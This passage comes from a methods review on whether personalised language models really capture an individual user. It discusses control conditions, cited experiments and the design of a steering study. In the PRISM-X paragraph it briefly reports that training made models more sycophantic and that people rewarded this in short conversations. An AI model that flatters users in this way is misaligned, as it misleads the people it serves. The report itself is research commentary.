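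Romanova and colleagues found the same pattern when they put the histories into the prompt as uncompressed text, with no training. Accuracy was 66.2 per cent with the user's own history, 63.9 with a similar user's, 60.7 with none and 58.3 with a random user's. A similar user's articles therefore gave more than half of the improvement over no history that the user's own articles gave.

On two writing tasks, replacing the user's own history with a random user's made little difference. Headlines scored 0.192 on ROUGE-1 with the user's own history and 0.186 with a random user's, and scholarly titles scored 0.501 with either. The system tested may have failed to extract what was personal in those histories. Still, experiments on steering style use the same two tasks, so a good score on them needs a control with the wrong user's data before it counts as evidence that the model has captured the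 user.

Sui and colleagues ran a test that is closer to steering. For each example in a user's history, they calculated the small change in activations that would most improve the model's answer. They then compared the directions of these changes with those that would help with the user's new requests. In news and film tagging, the directions were similar, even after the researchers removed what was typical of each label. On average, they matched better than when the researchers used a random user's history or one with matching labels. This suggests that activations can carry something about a user beyond her categories. But the researchers compared directions rather than answers, and a history with matching labels is a weaker control than a composite.

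### When a similar user is the worst substitute

Replacing a user's profile with a similar user's can reduce performance more than replacing it with a less similar user's. *PRIME* (2025) describes a system that predicts which replies a forum user will find persuasive, and tests it by replacing each user's profile and LoRA adapter with those of other users at four levels of similarity. The system performed best with the user's own profile and worst with those of the most similar users. Performance partly recovered as the profiles became less similar.

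The developers suggest that two people can post about the same subjects and be persuaded by different arguments. A similar user's profile then leads the model to apply the wrong preferences with confidence, while a very different user's profile has little effect. This could explain the contrast with the news task, where a user's topics largely predict her categories. If so, a study should include both similar and dissimilar users as controls, because which control is harder depends on the task.

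### Matched records and blind ratings

*Less Is Personal* applies a matched control to single records instead of whole histories. Its method for choosing a profile compares each of the user's records with three from other people. These match the user's record in task, content, relevance to the request, length and date, but the matching ignores what each person did. For example, a film review by Ruth might be matched with a stranger's review of a similar film, whatever rating the stranger gave.

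The researchers measured how much each profile raised the log-probability of the user's real answer, per token, on a frozen model.

| Profile | Gain over no profile |
|---|---|
| The user's own records | 0.041 |
| With a matched record from another user | 0.024 |
| With a random record from another user | 0.012 |
| Another user's whole profile | 0.005 |

Replacing the user's record with a matched one from another user removed about 40 per cent of the gain, which is good evidence that some of the benefit depended on whose record it was. The replacement affected answer quality much less. On an index where the user's own profile scores 100, the matched replacement scored 99.1 and the whole-profile swap scored 98.0.

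This control may miss some of what is personal. The researchers could find three good matches for only 87.5 per cent of records, and the ones they left out are probably the most distinctive. All the test users were existing users whose earlier records were available, so the results don't show how the method would work for people outside the training data. The paper's causal claims are only about how the frozen model responds to replacements, not about users.

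Three annotators then compared the method's headlines and paraphrased tweets with those from PURPLE, another method for choosing a profile. They saw the user's history but not which method had produced which text. They judged the new method's text more consistent with the user's style in about 61 per cent of comparisons and PURPLE's in about 18 per cent, with ties in the rest. Their agreement was moderate (kappa between 0.41 and 0.47).

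These ratings support the premise that an informed judge can recognise the result. They don't show that the user's own information caused it, because both methods used that information. To test this, the annotators could have compared texts written with the user's records to texts written with matched records from other people.

### What users themselves preferred

*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the largest of these tests with people, went back to 530 people who had rated chatbots' replies two years earlier. Each person talked to four models without knowing which was which. One was an ordinary Llama model, and another had a description of the person in its prompt. The researchers had trained the third on everyone's pooled ratings and also adapted the fourth to that person's own.

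People preferred the individually adapted model to the ordinary and prompted ones, but it was only slightly better than the model trained on pooled ratings. Without that comparison, the experiment would have seemed to show a large benefit from individual data. Training also made the models more sycophantic, which people rewarded in these short conversations.

These models had new weights, so the result is weak evidence of what steering can do. It does show that approval from the right person can't establish the cause. People's preferences may also have changed in two years, in which case the result would understate how useful fresh individual data would be. An average can also hide differences between users. In the scrambled-profile test by Hong and colleagues, genuine matching explained 66 per cent of the profile's effect for expressive users but 34 per cent for silent ones.

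### Whether it matters if similar users help

One could reply that if the model gives Ruth better answers, she doesn't care whether it learned from her or from people like her. Recommendation systems have long relied on data from similar users, and in the study by Jiang and colleagues, the best predictions of a person's views came from the people whose answers most resembled hers.

The composite control has a limit. Romanova and colleagues used each user's history to choose the articles for her composite, so it contains information about her even though she wrote none of it. If the model did equally well with her own history and the composite, that wouldn't mean her information was useless, only that the model used just the part that the matching preserved, mainly her topics.

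But accepting this reply means giving up the original claim. A model that does equally well with a similar user's history has adapted to people like Ruth, but hasn't been shown to capture anything that distinguishes her from them. Ruth will notice this if she dislikes jazz but the model puts it on her playlist because most cautious savers who eat no meat like it. An operator needs much weaker evidence to say the product is adapted to "users like you" than to say it has learned Ruth's style.

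Even if we accept the reply, the personalised model must also be compared with a strong baseline. If a model trained on everyone's data does as well without Ruth's history, she gains nothing from letting the operator store it.

### Controls for a steering study

Du and colleagues acknowledge in *FleetPilot* that the approximation behind steering doesn't "show that a contrast isolates user preference". To test whether a contrast does, researchers could make several vectors by the same method and add each at the same layer and relative strength.

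| Source of the vector | What it would mean if it worked as well as Ruth's |
|---|---|
| A random direction | Any disturbance of this size has the same effect |
| The average of many users' vectors | The benefit comes from what people's writing has in common |
| A similar user's texts | The benefit comes from habits Ruth shares with that user |
| Other people's texts, matched to Ruth's in topic, length and date | The benefit comes from her topics or the form of her texts |

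The study would also need to compare the steered model with the unsteered model and with a prompt containing Ruth's own texts. If the method trains any shared part, the researchers should train another version without personal histories. They should choose the layer and strength using one group of people and report results for another. They should also test a vector made from emails on a different task, such as reviews, and run the capability tests described earlier at the strength the study uses.

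Such a study would have to be large. For unseen users, the advantage was 0.65 points, with an interval extending about 1.65 points on either side. The interval would have to be about two and a half times narrower to distinguish an advantage of that size from zero, which would take roughly six times as many users, or about 2,000, if differences between users cause most of the uncertainty. A claim about Ruth in particular would need many requests from her. Romanova and colleagues had about five test articles per user and found that results for individuals were mostly noise.

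Finally, Ruth could judge pairs of emails without knowing which vector produced which email. The model would write one email in each pair using her own vector and the other using a vector from matched texts by other people, and she would pick the one that sounded more like her. If she were guessing, she would have about a 5 per cent chance of picking her own vector's email in at least 8 of 10 pairs, and about a 2 per cent chance of picking it in at least 15 of 20.
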